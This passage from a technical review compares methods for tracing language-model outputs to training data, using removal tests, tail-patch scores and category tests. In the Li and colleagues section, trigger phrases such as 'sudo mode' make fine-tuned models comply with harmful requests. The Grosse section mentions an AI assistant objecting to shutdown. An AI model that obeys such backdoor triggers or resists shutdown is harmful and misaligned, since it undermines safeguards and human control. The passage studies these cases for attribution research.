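The baseline could account for much of the difference. In the rerun, models retrained with nothing removed lost 14 of every 100 correct answers. If the 2023 models lost a similar share, the drops of 10 and 12 for BM25 and the proponents might not have been caused by deleting documents. Subtracting that loss from TRAK's drop of 34 would still leave about 20 points, well above the 8 in the rerun.

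The unequal totals also matter. When the researchers collected the top 500 documents for each fact in the rerun, they got between 4,800 and 18,200 in total, depending on the method.

The number of models probably mattered too, since a single model may not be enough for the published version. Format markers may also have mattered. In the 2022 study, including the end-of-sentence marker lowered TracIn's mean reciprocal rank by 0.25 with pretraining checkpoints but raised it slightly with fine-tuning checkpoints.

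The rerun did not vary these choices one at a time, so it can't show which mattered. But it does show that the comparison with BM25 is sensitive to details of the method. The version of TRAK with the 40-point drop differs from the one with the 8-point drop only in leaving out the factor 1 − p.

### Why removing the evidence did so little

The models retrained without any of the annotated proponents still got roughly three quarters of the 50 facts right. There are at least three possible reasons, and all of them could be true.

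The training data may contain more evidence than the labels cover. The 50 facts have about 230 proponents each, so their subjects are well documented and probably also appear in many sentences with indirect evidence or missing labels. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, small models likewise kept more than half of their learned facts after losing most of the direct evidence. If redundancy were the only explanation, though, BM25 should have done better, because it is good at finding sentences that mention the same names, labelled or not. Removing the sentences it selected caused a drop of only 15 points.

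The model may also have learned the facts, at least partly, before fine-tuning. Every retrained model started from the same pretrained mT5, which had already been trained on Wikipedia, and deleting fine-tuning examples can't undo that. The rerun also defined a new fact more loosely than in 2022. It required only that the pretrained model's top prediction be wrong, so the right answer could have ranked second. In that case, the model may have learned more from fine-tuning about how to respond to the template than about the fact.

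If so, the most influential documents would be those from which the model learns an answer pattern. For example, a sentence about Germany's capital might help it answer a query about Poland's. Such patterns could help a model with many FTRACE-TREX queries, because the 31,479 queries use just 41 relations and 2,266 objects.

The rerun supports this last reading, at least for the gradient-based methods. Besides the 50 chosen facts, the researchers tested 5,797 other new facts that share a relation with one of them. Removing the documents chosen by EK-FAC with negative log-odds lowered accuracy on these other facts by 15.3 points, compared with 11.7 for TRAK with negative log-odds, 2.4 for BM25 and 1.1 for the proponents. Accuracy on 2,590 facts with unrelated relations changed by at most 4 points in every case, so a general loss of training data doesn't explain the drop. The researchers conclude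 that the highest-ranked documents include some that teach a relation's answer pattern.

### Does collateral forgetting count as attribution?

Ranking pattern documents high is correct by the definition of influence. But each of these documents may also influence hundreds of other answers, so a method could do well in this experiment by returning the same list of pattern documents for every query about native languages. That list would provide no information about the particular person in a query.

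One rough way to separate the two effects is to subtract the loss on other facts with the same relation from the loss on the 50 chosen facts:

| Documents removed (11,522) | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts with the same relations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, negative log-odds | 44 | 15.3 | 29 |
| TRAK, negative log-odds | 40 | 11.7 | 28 |
| EK-FAC, published | 30 | 10.9 | 19 |
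| Grad-Dot, negative log-odds | 22 | 8.4 | 14 |
| BM25 | 15 | 2.4 | 13 |
| Annotated proponents | 9 | 1.1 | 8 |
| TRAK, published | 8 | 4.2 | 4 |

EK-FAC still has a clear lead over BM25 on this measure, so damage to whole relations doesn't fully explain its advantage. Grad-Dot's documents did more damage than BM25's overall, but that lead almost disappears for damage specific to the chosen facts.

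The subtraction probably removes too little. Sentences about other people who work for the BBC may teach the model to answer "BBC", which would help with the Mishal Husain query much more than with queries about people at other employers. Deleting those sentences would then count as damage specific to her query, even though they aren't about her. A stricter control would compare each chosen fact with others that share both its relation and its answer.

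Which figure matters depends on the purpose. The full drop is the right one for understanding how the model came to give an answer, because the patterns are part of the explanation. If the aim is to make a model forget one claim by deleting data, harm to other facts is a drawback. Removing BM25's selection made the model forget fewer of the chosen facts, but did far less harm to the others.

The rerun's removal experiment leaves out some simpler methods that might narrow EK-FAC's lead. It doesn't test a separate text encoder or RepSim, and either might find pattern documents, because sentences about other people's employers resemble the query in meaning. It also doesn't test removing random training examples that have the same answer as the query. Akyürek and colleagues used a baseline of this kind for retrieval, where it did badly, with a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.15, but it might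 do much better in a removal experiment. The results on FTRACE-TREX therefore show that a good gradient-based method can find influential documents that BM25 misses, but not that finding them requires gradients.

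## Tracing outputs to pretraining data

The FTRACE-TREX experiments involve facts that a model learned in fine-tuning, and researchers can afford to repeat fine-tuning with some of the data left out. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, which hardly anyone can afford to repeat. Comparisons at pretraining scale therefore rely on weaker evidence, mainly annotated support, tail-patch scores and the overlap between rankings.

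### TrackStar on a web corpus

Chang and colleagues pretrained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, a public web corpus of 365 million passages. They then used TrackStar to score every passage for the largest model. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

The facts come from TREx, the Wikipedia-based collection behind FTRACE-TREX. Chang and colleagues wrote a prompt for each of 97 relations, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". The 8-billion-parameter model answered 32.4% of these prompts correctly. For the comparison, they drew 5,415 facts, balanced by how many C4 passages mention both entities, from fewer than ten to several hundred thousand. Every query contains the correct answer, so for the 1,592 facts that the model got wrong, the methods are tracing an answer it didn't give.

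The search covered two collections. One has 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with an average of 2.5 labelled as evidence for each fact. The other is C4 itself, where a separate language model classified each retrieved passage by whether it entailed the fact. In a manual check, about 12% of these classifications were wrong.

The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Recall at 10 is the share of facts with at least one supporting text in the top ten, and tail-patch scores are in percentage points. Gecko is a separate text encoder.

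| Method | Wikipedia: mean reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: recall at 10 | Wikipedia: tail-patch | C4: mean reciprocal rank | C4: recall at 10 | C4: tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | 0.41 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | 0.31 | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90 | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| TrackStar without R | 0.300 | 41.3% | 0.71 | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
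| TrackStar without R or scaling to unit length | – | – | – | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.1% | −0.02 | – | – | – |
| Annotated sentences | – | – | 0.52 | – | – | – |

BM25, a text search method, and Gecko, an embedding model, were much better than the attribution method TrackStar at finding text that states a given fact. But a training step on the text TrackStar chose raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as a step on the text they chose. TrackStar's choices also had more effect than the annotated evidence. The same was true of TRAK's choices in a 2023 test that removed documents and retrained the model.

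The Wikipedia labels slightly favour word matching, since some sentences count as evidence just because they name both entities and appear in an abstract that states the fact. This probably doesn't explain BM25's lead, because the lead is even larger on C4, where the labels come from a model that judges entailment.

The tail-patch results need more caution. The models were trained on C4 but not on the Wikipedia collection, so the C4 scores are more relevant. The test may also favour gradient methods, but the plain inner product of gradients did much worse than BM25 on C4, so using gradients isn't enough to do well on it. When the gradients weren't scaled to unit length, long and irrelevant passages often ranked at the top. Chang and colleagues were somewhat surprised that scaling raised the tail-patch scores, and concluded that scaling mostly removes noise.

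TRAK's results show that small benchmarks can be misleading. With only 300 wrong candidates per fact, Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401, close to the published figure. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, the score fell to 0.001. Much of the problem was that TRAK applies its correction for confident predictions once per document. Applying it to each token instead raised the score to 0.122.

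TrackStar's advantage may not extend to longer outputs. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* compares methods on a small GPT-2-type model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, using 25 texts the model generated. One training step on BM25's top ten passages changed a text's likelihood by 57.0% on average, compared with 8.9% for TrackStar's passages and 8.8% for random ones. On a second model, trained on literary texts, the changes were 103.0% for BM25, 56.2% for TrackStar and 50.0% for random passages.

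This test counts falls in likelihood as well as rises, so it measures something slightly different from Chang and colleagues' score. It also uses a simpler version of TrackStar, without the part of R that comes from the queries, and the paper is promoting a rival method. Still, BM25's lead is large enough to take seriously. BM25 may do better here because a model's own sentences repeat more of the wording of its training data than a one-word answer can.

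### Top-ranked passages that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues also examined what TrackStar retrieved from C4. For facts whose entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. Another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Across all facts, 62% of the top-ranked passages contained at least part of the answer.

Some of the other passages suggest how a model might guess. For a query about the Ethiopian Alemayehu Shumye, who died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor called Alemayehu who writes on human rights in Ethiopia. The first name alone makes Addis Ababa a reasonable guess. For "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney", the top passage begins "Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw", which doesn't mention Disney but shows how to complete such a sentence.

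Both passages share words with their queries, so BM25 would also give them a positive score. TrackStar's lists are therefore somewhat related to wording, even where they leave out the supporting text. Other results look like plain errors, such as the top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit, which was an announcement for a podcast about comics and films.

The share of supporting passages fell again for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 passages. Chang and colleagues suggest saturation as one reason. Some of these "facts" are also artefacts of automatic labelling, such as a query for the country that "City" is in.

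They then searched for the sources of the 1,592 answers marked wrong, with the model's own answer included in the query. For 28.5% of these, at least one of the top ten passages supported the answer. Many of these answers were correct, so the supporting passages were not necessarily false. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor where the benchmark expected "comedian", and had placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, which also has a Victoria Park, instead of Australia. Far more passages matched the answer only partially, which suggests that most of the errors were guesses and had no single false source.

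### Do influence and support converge?

TrackStar found supporting sentences more often for larger models and later in training. Chang and colleagues think this suggests that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact and less on hints from names or sentence patterns. That is plausible, because a model with enough capacity to store a fact can depend less on such hints.

The trend comes from TrackStar's estimates, so it could also mean that the gradients of better models are less noisy. Measuring how much the annotated sentences change models of each size would help distinguish between the two explanations. In the largest model, a training step on the annotated sentences still had a smaller effect than one on TrackStar's choices, so influence and support had not fully converged.

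### Facts and procedures

The distinction between influence and support matters more for reasoning, because the document that teaches a method may not contain the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million documents sampled from the models' shared pretraining data, with 40 factual queries and 40 reasoning queries for each model. The reasoning queries covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both.

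The researchers looked for the answer to each query in its 500 highest-ranked documents, the top 0.01%. They searched for keywords, had a larger language model read the documents, and checked the hits by hand. They found the answer for 55% of the factual queries with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning queries, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even though they also counted answers whose steps were spread over several documents.

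The fall from 55% to 30% does not necessarily contradict the trend Chang and colleagues found, because the two models mostly answered different factual questions. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as what year Yale's Beinecke Library opened, and a sample of the corpus is less likely to include a page that answers an obscure question.

Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries in documents that EK-FAC had ranked outside the top 500. The model was therefore trained on text with some of the same calculations, so missing documents don't fully explain the reasoning result.

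The documents it did rank high often showed how to solve the problem. For the slope queries, Ruis and colleagues found formulas or code for calculating a slope in the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 queries with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line. A document that scored high for one slope query also tended to score high for the others, even though the queries used different numbers. Most factual queries showed no such correlation.

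Shared wording could produce the same pattern, since the slope queries resemble each other. To test this, the researchers wrote control queries that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and the scores for these mostly didn't correlate. This is good evidence that the scores reflect more than wording, though the researchers attribute some of the correlation to the format of the worked steps.

The result from Ruis and colleagues is weaker evidence that finding the documents requires gradients, because they didn't run BM25 on the same queries. A search for "slope" would probably turn up many pages that explain how to calculate one. The arithmetic queries would be a harder test for BM25, because a page that works through other numbers might share few words with the query besides "calculate".

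The researchers also ranked only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data, so the models might depend on rare documents outside the sample, including pages with the exact answers. They consider this unlikely for simple arithmetic but can't rule it out. They also couldn't retrain the models without the procedural documents. In a separate fine-tuning experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highly lowered accuracy more than removing random examples or those with similar gradients.

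### Text search as a first stage

Scoring every document with gradients is often too slow, so researchers may use text search to narrow the candidates first. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* did this with TF-IDF for some of its searches.

Such a filter can't find an influential document whose wording is too different from the query's. For example, "Varsovia es la capital de Polonia" states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, but it shares only the word "capital" with the English query. Ruis and colleagues often found answers to English factual questions in highly ranked documents in other languages, including Spanish and Portuguese. A filter would also tend to remove the worked examples and sentence patterns that make influence differ from support. If a study ranks only filtered documents, finding that they resemble the query reveals little about the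 model, because the filter selected them for that resemblance.

To check for this, Grosse and colleagues searched some of the data without the filter. They made the search practical by processing dozens of queries together, so that each training document's gradient could be used for all of them. In one query, an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the highest-ranked passages shared few words with this query, so a filter could easily have removed them. For an 810-million-parameter model, all of the top 20 passages repeated short phrases from the query. A word filter may therefore remove more of the influential passages as models grow. However, the unfiltered search covered only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, and Grosse and colleagues expected that it had missed passages with even more influence.

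### How far BM25 and EK-FAC agree

Anders and colleagues give figures for how much a filter might lose. They compared BM25 with EK-FAC on six small models: OLMo2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama3.2-1B, Gemma3-1B and two sizes of GPT-2. Each model completed 100 prompts, such as "A cat's favorite activity is usually", and both methods ranked 100,000 web documents for each prompt. The table shows, for OLMo2-1B, how often one method's top 100 documents appeared near the top of the other's ranking.

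| Part of the other ranking | BM25's top 100 found in EK-FAC's ranking | EK-FAC's top 100 found in BM25's ranking | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 11% | 11% | 0.1% |
| Top 1,000 | 34% | 28% | 1% |
| Top 20,000 | about 80% | about 65% | 20% |

Keeping only BM25's top 1,000 documents would have removed 72 of the 100 that EK-FAC ranked highest. Keeping BM25's top fifth would still have removed about 35. BM25 is therefore a poor first filter for finding EK-FAC's top 100, at least in this collection.

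EK-FAC ranked BM25's top documents higher than BM25 ranked EK-FAC's. This held for all six models, though for Gemma3-1B only within about the top 5,000. Agreement between the two methods ranged from almost complete to none, depending on the query. For a prompt about opening a locked door, the document BM25 ranked third was an irrelevant one about Scrum, a way of organising projects. EK-FAC ranked it 9,772nd.

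A plain inner product of gradients, used instead of EK-FAC, shared only 1% of its top 100 results with BM25. Adding the Hessian raised the overlap to 11%, and an approximation of the Hessian that takes less compute gave an overlap between those two figures. Anders and colleagues conclude that better influence estimates agree more with text similarity.

That agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because nobody retrained these models to see which documents matter. Agreement may have increased simply because the rankings were less noisy. For example, if the Hessian keeps documents with unusually large gradients from ranking high for unrelated queries, the rankings would agree better with any sensible ordering by topic. Chang and colleagues found that Gecko was much better than TrackStar at finding supporting text but had a much lower tail-patch score, which measures effect on the model.

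Anders and colleagues ranked documents from the same random sample of DCLM, an open pretraining corpus, for all six models, regardless of each model's own training data. Some of the ranked documents may therefore have played no part in a model's training, which also limits what the scores mean. The ranking uses the absolute size of each document's influence, so text that makes the response less likely can reach the top.

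They propose using BM25 to find candidates and influence scores to reorder them. This could save a lot of computation, since they estimate that computing influence for 1,000 prompts and 1 billion documents would take about 20 days on 1,024 current graphics processors.

Their test of this proposal is only a proof of concept. For each query, they mixed BM25's top 100 documents with 100 random ones and checked whether EK-FAC scored BM25's documents higher. It usually did, with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. This doesn't show that reordering BM25's list by EK-FAC score improves it, because the labels come from BM25 and nobody tested the new order against support or retraining. In the reverse test, BM25 separated EK-FAC's top 100 from random documents with an AUC of 0.63, which is further evidence that BM25 would miss many documents that EK-FAC ranks as influential.

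### OLMoTrace, a system built on text matching

OLMoTrace looks for the longest runs of words that a response shares with the training data, including fine-tuning data, rather than using influence scores. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence or begin in the middle of a word.

Searching trillions of tokens for every possible phrase in a response would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase in this index works like looking up a word in a dictionary. If the exact phrase is missing, the entry just before or just after where it would appear shares the longest possible beginning with it. One lookup for each token of the response finds all the longest matches.

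The tool then keeps the runs that would be least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their individual words are. This favours long runs and unusual words. The average response in Liu and colleagues' tests has 458 tokens, from which the tool keeps 23 runs. It fetches up to ten documents for each run, picking ten at random if the run occurs in more. For a sentence as common as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", it would show an arbitrary handful out of thousands. BM25 then orders the fetched documents by their similarity to the prompt and response together.

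Liu and colleagues had a human expert rate how relevant the top documents were to each of 98 conversations, on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document scored 1.90 on average, and the top five scored 1.43. The researchers then adjusted the settings using the language model GPT-4o as the judge, which raised GPT-4o's average rating for the top five from 1.28 to 1.50. These ratings measure how well a document fits the topic, not whether it influenced the response.

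The developers present the tool as a way to explore where a model may have learned a sequence of words, and they warn against treating matches as causes. Their examples include a claim about the Space Needle, a phrase in a Tolkien-style story that also occurs in fan fiction about hobbits, and a calculation from a mathematics competition that appears verbatim in the fine-tuning data. The user can open each matching document and judge the match in context.

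Exact matching works less well when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on code whose variables and functions have been renamed. OLMoTrace beat HST, a competing method, on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable or function, but its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name breaks a match into shorter pieces, which occur in so many programs that the true source no longer ranks first.

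Even when OLMoTrace finds matches, they may not be in the part of the response that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies it to moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so these percentages don't show that the model copies its decisions less often. But a decision of a word or two is too short for exact matching to be much use, and a match in the reasoning doesn't show why the model made that decision.

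## Embedding similarity against gradient scores in fine-tuned models

When researchers compare attribution methods on fine-tuning data, the low-compute baseline is usually embedding similarity rather than text search, and it has often beaten gradient-based methods. However, many of the tests count a method as right if its top-ranked example belongs to the same category as the query. Such tests may measure how well a method recognises a kind of text more than how well it finds what caused an output.

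### Early comparisons on text and images

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, fine-tuned BERT, a small language model often used as a text classifier, on two tasks: labelling sentences as positive or negative, and judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). They tested three similarity measures, computed from the model's vectors just before the output layer, and five gradient-based scores. For each of 50 test examples, they deleted the 50 or 500 training examples a method ranked highest, retrained the model and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer fell.

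| Average fall in probability | Sentiment, 50 deleted | Sentiment, 500 deleted | Entailment, 50 deleted | Entailment, 500 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Embedding similarity (range of three) | 0.03–0.07 | 0.43–0.54 | 0.09–0.11 | 0.27–0.31 |
| Gradient-based (range of five) | 0.05–0.11 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.23–0.45 |

Neither embedding similarity nor gradient scores were consistently better, and with only 50 test examples the small differences mean little. Similarity was far faster, taking less than 0.0001 seconds per test example, compared with about five minutes for an influence function over BERT's top five layers.

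The deletion experiment used gradients from only the last layer, so its gradient scores are closely related to embedding similarity. A gradient in that layer is the product of the embedding and the model's error. With two classes, the errors on two examples point in the same direction if their labels match and in opposite directions if they don't. Ignoring the layer's constant term, Grad-Cos on the sentiment task is therefore the cosine of the embeddings, with the sign flipped when the labels differ.

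Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether the methods could expose entailment models' tendency to guess that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. When BERT made this mistake, the training examples closest to the query by cosine similarity of BERT's own hidden states had an average word overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for random examples. The average was 0.55 for examples retrieved by Grad-Cos, 0.43 for the plain inner product of gradients, and 0.38 for SBERT, a separate encoder. In this test, BERT's hidden states carried information about its decisions that SBERT's embeddings lacked.

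When a training example was used as its own query on the sentiment task, cosine similarity always ranked it first and Grad-Cos did so 95.9% of the time. The plain inner product almost never did, because a few examples with large gradients ranked highest for every query.

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2021) had reported the same weakness and recommended the cosine of gradients. One of its tests, the identical class test, checks whether the top-ranked training example has the same class as the query. The test is easy to run because it needs no retraining, and later work on language models adopted the idea.

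Embedding similarity did better in work on images. In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla and colleagues (2023) ranked training images by the similarity of their features, which were computed by a network pretrained without labels. On two standard image datasets, this matched or beat attribution methods that take far more computation.

### A test of influence functions on larger models

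Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found a much wider gap. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. They then compared RepSim with three gradient-based scores, Grad-Dot, LiSSA and DataInf. The last two approximate the influence function. LiSSA is an iterative procedure that Koh and Liang also used, and DataInf inverts a separate matrix for each training example and averages the results.

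There were three tasks. In the first, the training data mixed 20 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer, with harmless instructions, and a method had to trace the model's harmful answers to those 20. The second used ordinary datasets whose classes were five emotions, ten ways of rewriting a sentence or ten kinds of arithmetic problem, and a method had to find training examples from the same class as the query. In the third, phrases such as "sudo mode" at the end of a harmful request made the model comply, and a method had to find training examples with the same phrase as the query.

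The table shows how often the top-ranked example belonged to the right category. The gradient columns show the best of the three scores in each case.

| Task | Llama 2, best gradient score | Llama 2, RepSim | Mistral, best gradient score | Mistral, RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the set | 95.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Harmful data, 25% | 52.5% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 98.3% |
| Harmful data, 8% | 7.3% | 97.7% | 21.2% | 96.0% |
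| Emotions | 33.2% | 88.5% | 43.8% | 92.2% |
| Sentence rewriting | 39.0% | 100% | 54.1% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems | 99.0% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |
| One trigger phrase | 73.0% | 100% | 82.0% | 100% |
| Three trigger phrases | 52.0% | 100% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Five trigger phrases | 42.6% | 100% | 20.0% | 95.7% |

RepSim nearly always ranked an example of the right category first, but it was less accurate further down the list. When 8% of the data was harmful, 51% of its top 20 examples for Llama 2 were harmful, compared with only 16% for Mistral. The Mistral figure is about twice what random selection would give.

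### Do these tasks reward recognising a category?

All three tasks define the influential examples by their category, so a method could score perfectly by recognising that category. In one case, Llama 2 had explained how to commit insider trading. RepSim's top match was a harmful example about stealing someone's identity, while DataInf's was about recycling paper. But a simple filter for harmful text would also have ranked the identity theft example higher, with no access to the model. The trigger task looks even easier, because a search for the words "sudo mode" should find every example that contains them. Li and colleagues tested neither BM25 nor a separate text encoder, so their results don't show whether RepSim needed the model's hidden states.

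For the harmful data, at least, an example's category is a reasonable proxy for whether it caused the model's behavior. Llama 2 complied with 0.24% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning, 0.48% after training on harmless examples alone, and about 90% after training on the harmful ones, with or without harmless examples mixed in. The harmful examples caused the change as a group, but this doesn't establish that the one RepSim ranks first mattered more than the other 19, or that the model would have refused without it.

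The assumption is weaker for the ordinary classes. Two of the ten ways of rewriting a sentence are "capitalize every word" and "capitalize every other letter". An example of one may well help the model learn the other, but the scoring would count that attribution as a mistake.

In their one check that involved training, Li and colleagues pooled each method's top-ranked examples across all the test examples and fine-tuned new models on those alone. RepSim's selections produced better models for the emotion and rewriting tasks, and all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. RepSim is therefore a good way to choose training data for these tasks. Its advantage may come partly from variety, because a method that ranks the same few examples first for every query will produce a pooled selection that lacks whole classes. Deleting each method's selection and retraining would have tested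 influence more directly.

### Three explanations for the poor gradient scores

Li and colleagues first blame the approximation of the Hessian. They argue that the fine-tuned model's Hessian H has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions, so the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ. Multiplying by I/λ rescales every score equally, which would reduce an influence function to Grad-Dot. This is consistent with their results, where LiSSA and Grad-Dot had accuracies within one percentage point of each other in 16 of 18 tests.

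As a claim about influence functions in general, the argument doesn't hold. Their derivation expands the inverse as

(H + λI)⁻¹ = I/λ − H/λ² + H²/λ³ − …

and keeps the first terms. This requires every curvature to be small compared with λ, which low rank doesn't guarantee. Take λ = 0.1. A flat direction gets a factor of 10, as I/λ says, but a direction with curvature 10 gets 1/10.1, or about 0.1. The few curved directions are also the ones that matter. Under the Gauss–Newton approximation, moving along a flat direction changes no prediction on the training data (beyond shifts that leave the probabilities alone), so the training gradients lie entirely in the curved ones.

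The near-identical scores may therefore reflect heavy damping or LiSSA's ten iterations, and a better approximation could still help. In the 2026 rerun on FTRACE-TREX, removing the documents chosen by published EK-FAC did about four times as much damage as removing those chosen by published Grad-Dot.

Their second explanation is that nobody can be sure when fine-tuning has converged. RepSim's accuracy stayed high throughout training, whereas the gradient scores were unstable. The instability may be related to the shrinking gradients of confident predictions, because the harmful-data models trained for up to 50 passes over at most a few hundred examples.

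The third explanation, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions rely on changes in parameters, which may not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 whether the data was harmless or harmful, but only the harmful data destroyed its refusals. These figures measure only how far the parameters moved, whereas an influence score also depends on the direction, because it multiplies the shift by the query's gradient. If that gradient is (1, 0), a shift of (0.13, 0) changes the predicted loss by 0.13, while an equally long shift of (0, 0.13) leaves it unchanged.

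A more ordinary cause may be that all three gradient scores are inner products without scaling to unit length, the version that had already failed in the BERT experiments. With 8% harmful data, Grad-Dot ranked a harmful example first for Llama 2 only 0.1% of the time, compared with 8% for a random choice. That would happen if a few harmless examples with large gradients ranked first for nearly every query.

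### AirRep and the difference between labels and retraining

Sun and colleagues scored several methods both by category and by retraining, which shows how far the two measures agree. They used four fine-tuning datasets: FLAN, a collection of 66 language tasks; Alpaca and Tulu, which contain instructions and responses; and SafeRLHF, in which every response is labeled safe or unsafe. For the retraining test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 random subsets of each dataset and calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

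| LDS | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn (one checkpoint, unit length) | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LoGra, 1,152 numbers per example | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| LoGra, 18,432 numbers | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| TF-IDF | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
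| GTE-Small, a separate encoder | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| AirRep | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

On three of the datasets, GTE-Small and the averaged hidden states predicted almost nothing about the retrained models. TF-IDF did better, and the gradient-based methods did better still. But on SafeRLHF, GTE-Small matched the largest version of LoGra, and TF-IDF came close. This is probably because the loss on a safe or unsafe response depends mostly on how much text of the same kind the training subset contains, which any measure of similarity can detect.

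The category test then checked whether the top-ranked training examples matched the query: for FLAN, in task; for Tulu, in source dataset; and for SafeRLHF, in safety label.

| Correct category | FLAN | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, 1,152 numbers per example | 71.6% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| LoGra, 18,432 numbers | 85.4% | 86.0% | 83.2% |
| GTE-Small | 50.6% | 76.6% | 90.6% |
| AirRep | 86.4% | 88.2% | 87.2% |

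On Tulu, GTE-Small and the smaller LoGra both scored 76.6% at finding the right category, but their LDS was 0.01 and 0.10 respectively. On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small found the right category more often than AirRep, but AirRep's LDS was much higher. A high score on a category test is therefore poor evidence that a method can predict the effect of training data, which weakens the case against influence functions based on RepSim's results on harmful data.

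LoGra's results also suggest that gradients can be used to recognise categories if the method uses them well. The larger version was 85% accurate at choosing among FLAN's 66 tasks, while the gradient scores of Li and colleagues reached at most 54% with ten kinds of sentence rewriting. The two studies used different models and data, but they also differed in method, since Sun and colleagues corrected LoGra's gradients for curvature and scaled them to unit length.

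Some of the embeddings' low LDS could come from the way the measure adds up scores. Sun and colleagues tried giving GTE-Small's higher-scoring examples more weight, as AirRep does. This helped only slightly, but the weighting was mild. If the vectors have unit length, an example with a cosine of 0.9 gets only 1.8 times the weight of one with a cosine of 0.3. AirRep itself provides stronger evidence against blaming the measure. Without the weighting, it still had an average LDS of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the encoder it started from. Plain sums of embedding scores can therefore predict retraining if the encoder has been trained to do so.

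AirRep had some advantages in this comparison. One version was trained on FLAN data, though not on the test examples. For the other three datasets, Sun and colleagues took the gradients from a model fine-tuned on separate conversations, so those gradients may have been less informative than ones from a model trained on the scored data. But AirRep transferred well to other models. The encoder trained on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as the best gradient methods for Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it beat LoGra even when LoGra used that model's own gradients.

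They also used each method to choose 1,000 training examples for each FLAN task and fine-tuned models on the selections. The gradient-based methods LoGra and LESS (which was designed for selecting training data) chose better examples than TF-IDF or GTE-Small, and AirRep did about as well as LoGra and LESS.

### What the embeddings save

AirRep processes training examples almost 100 times faster than gradient-based methods. Choosing FLAN data with LoGra or LESS took longer than fine-tuning on the full dataset would have.

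AirRep scores examples faster than LoGra but must first be trained. Sun and colleagues put the break-even point at about 475,000 training examples, which take either method 5.6 hours on one A100 graphics processor, including AirRep's training. In 24 hours, AirRep can score more than 100 million examples and LoGra about 2 million. These figures are for a version of AirRep trained just long enough to match the smaller LoGra. Training the full version took about 25 hours on eight processors, or 200 processor-hours, in which LoGra could score roughly 17 million examples at the same speed. Anyone who can reuse the published encoder can skip this training.

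### How far the rankings agree

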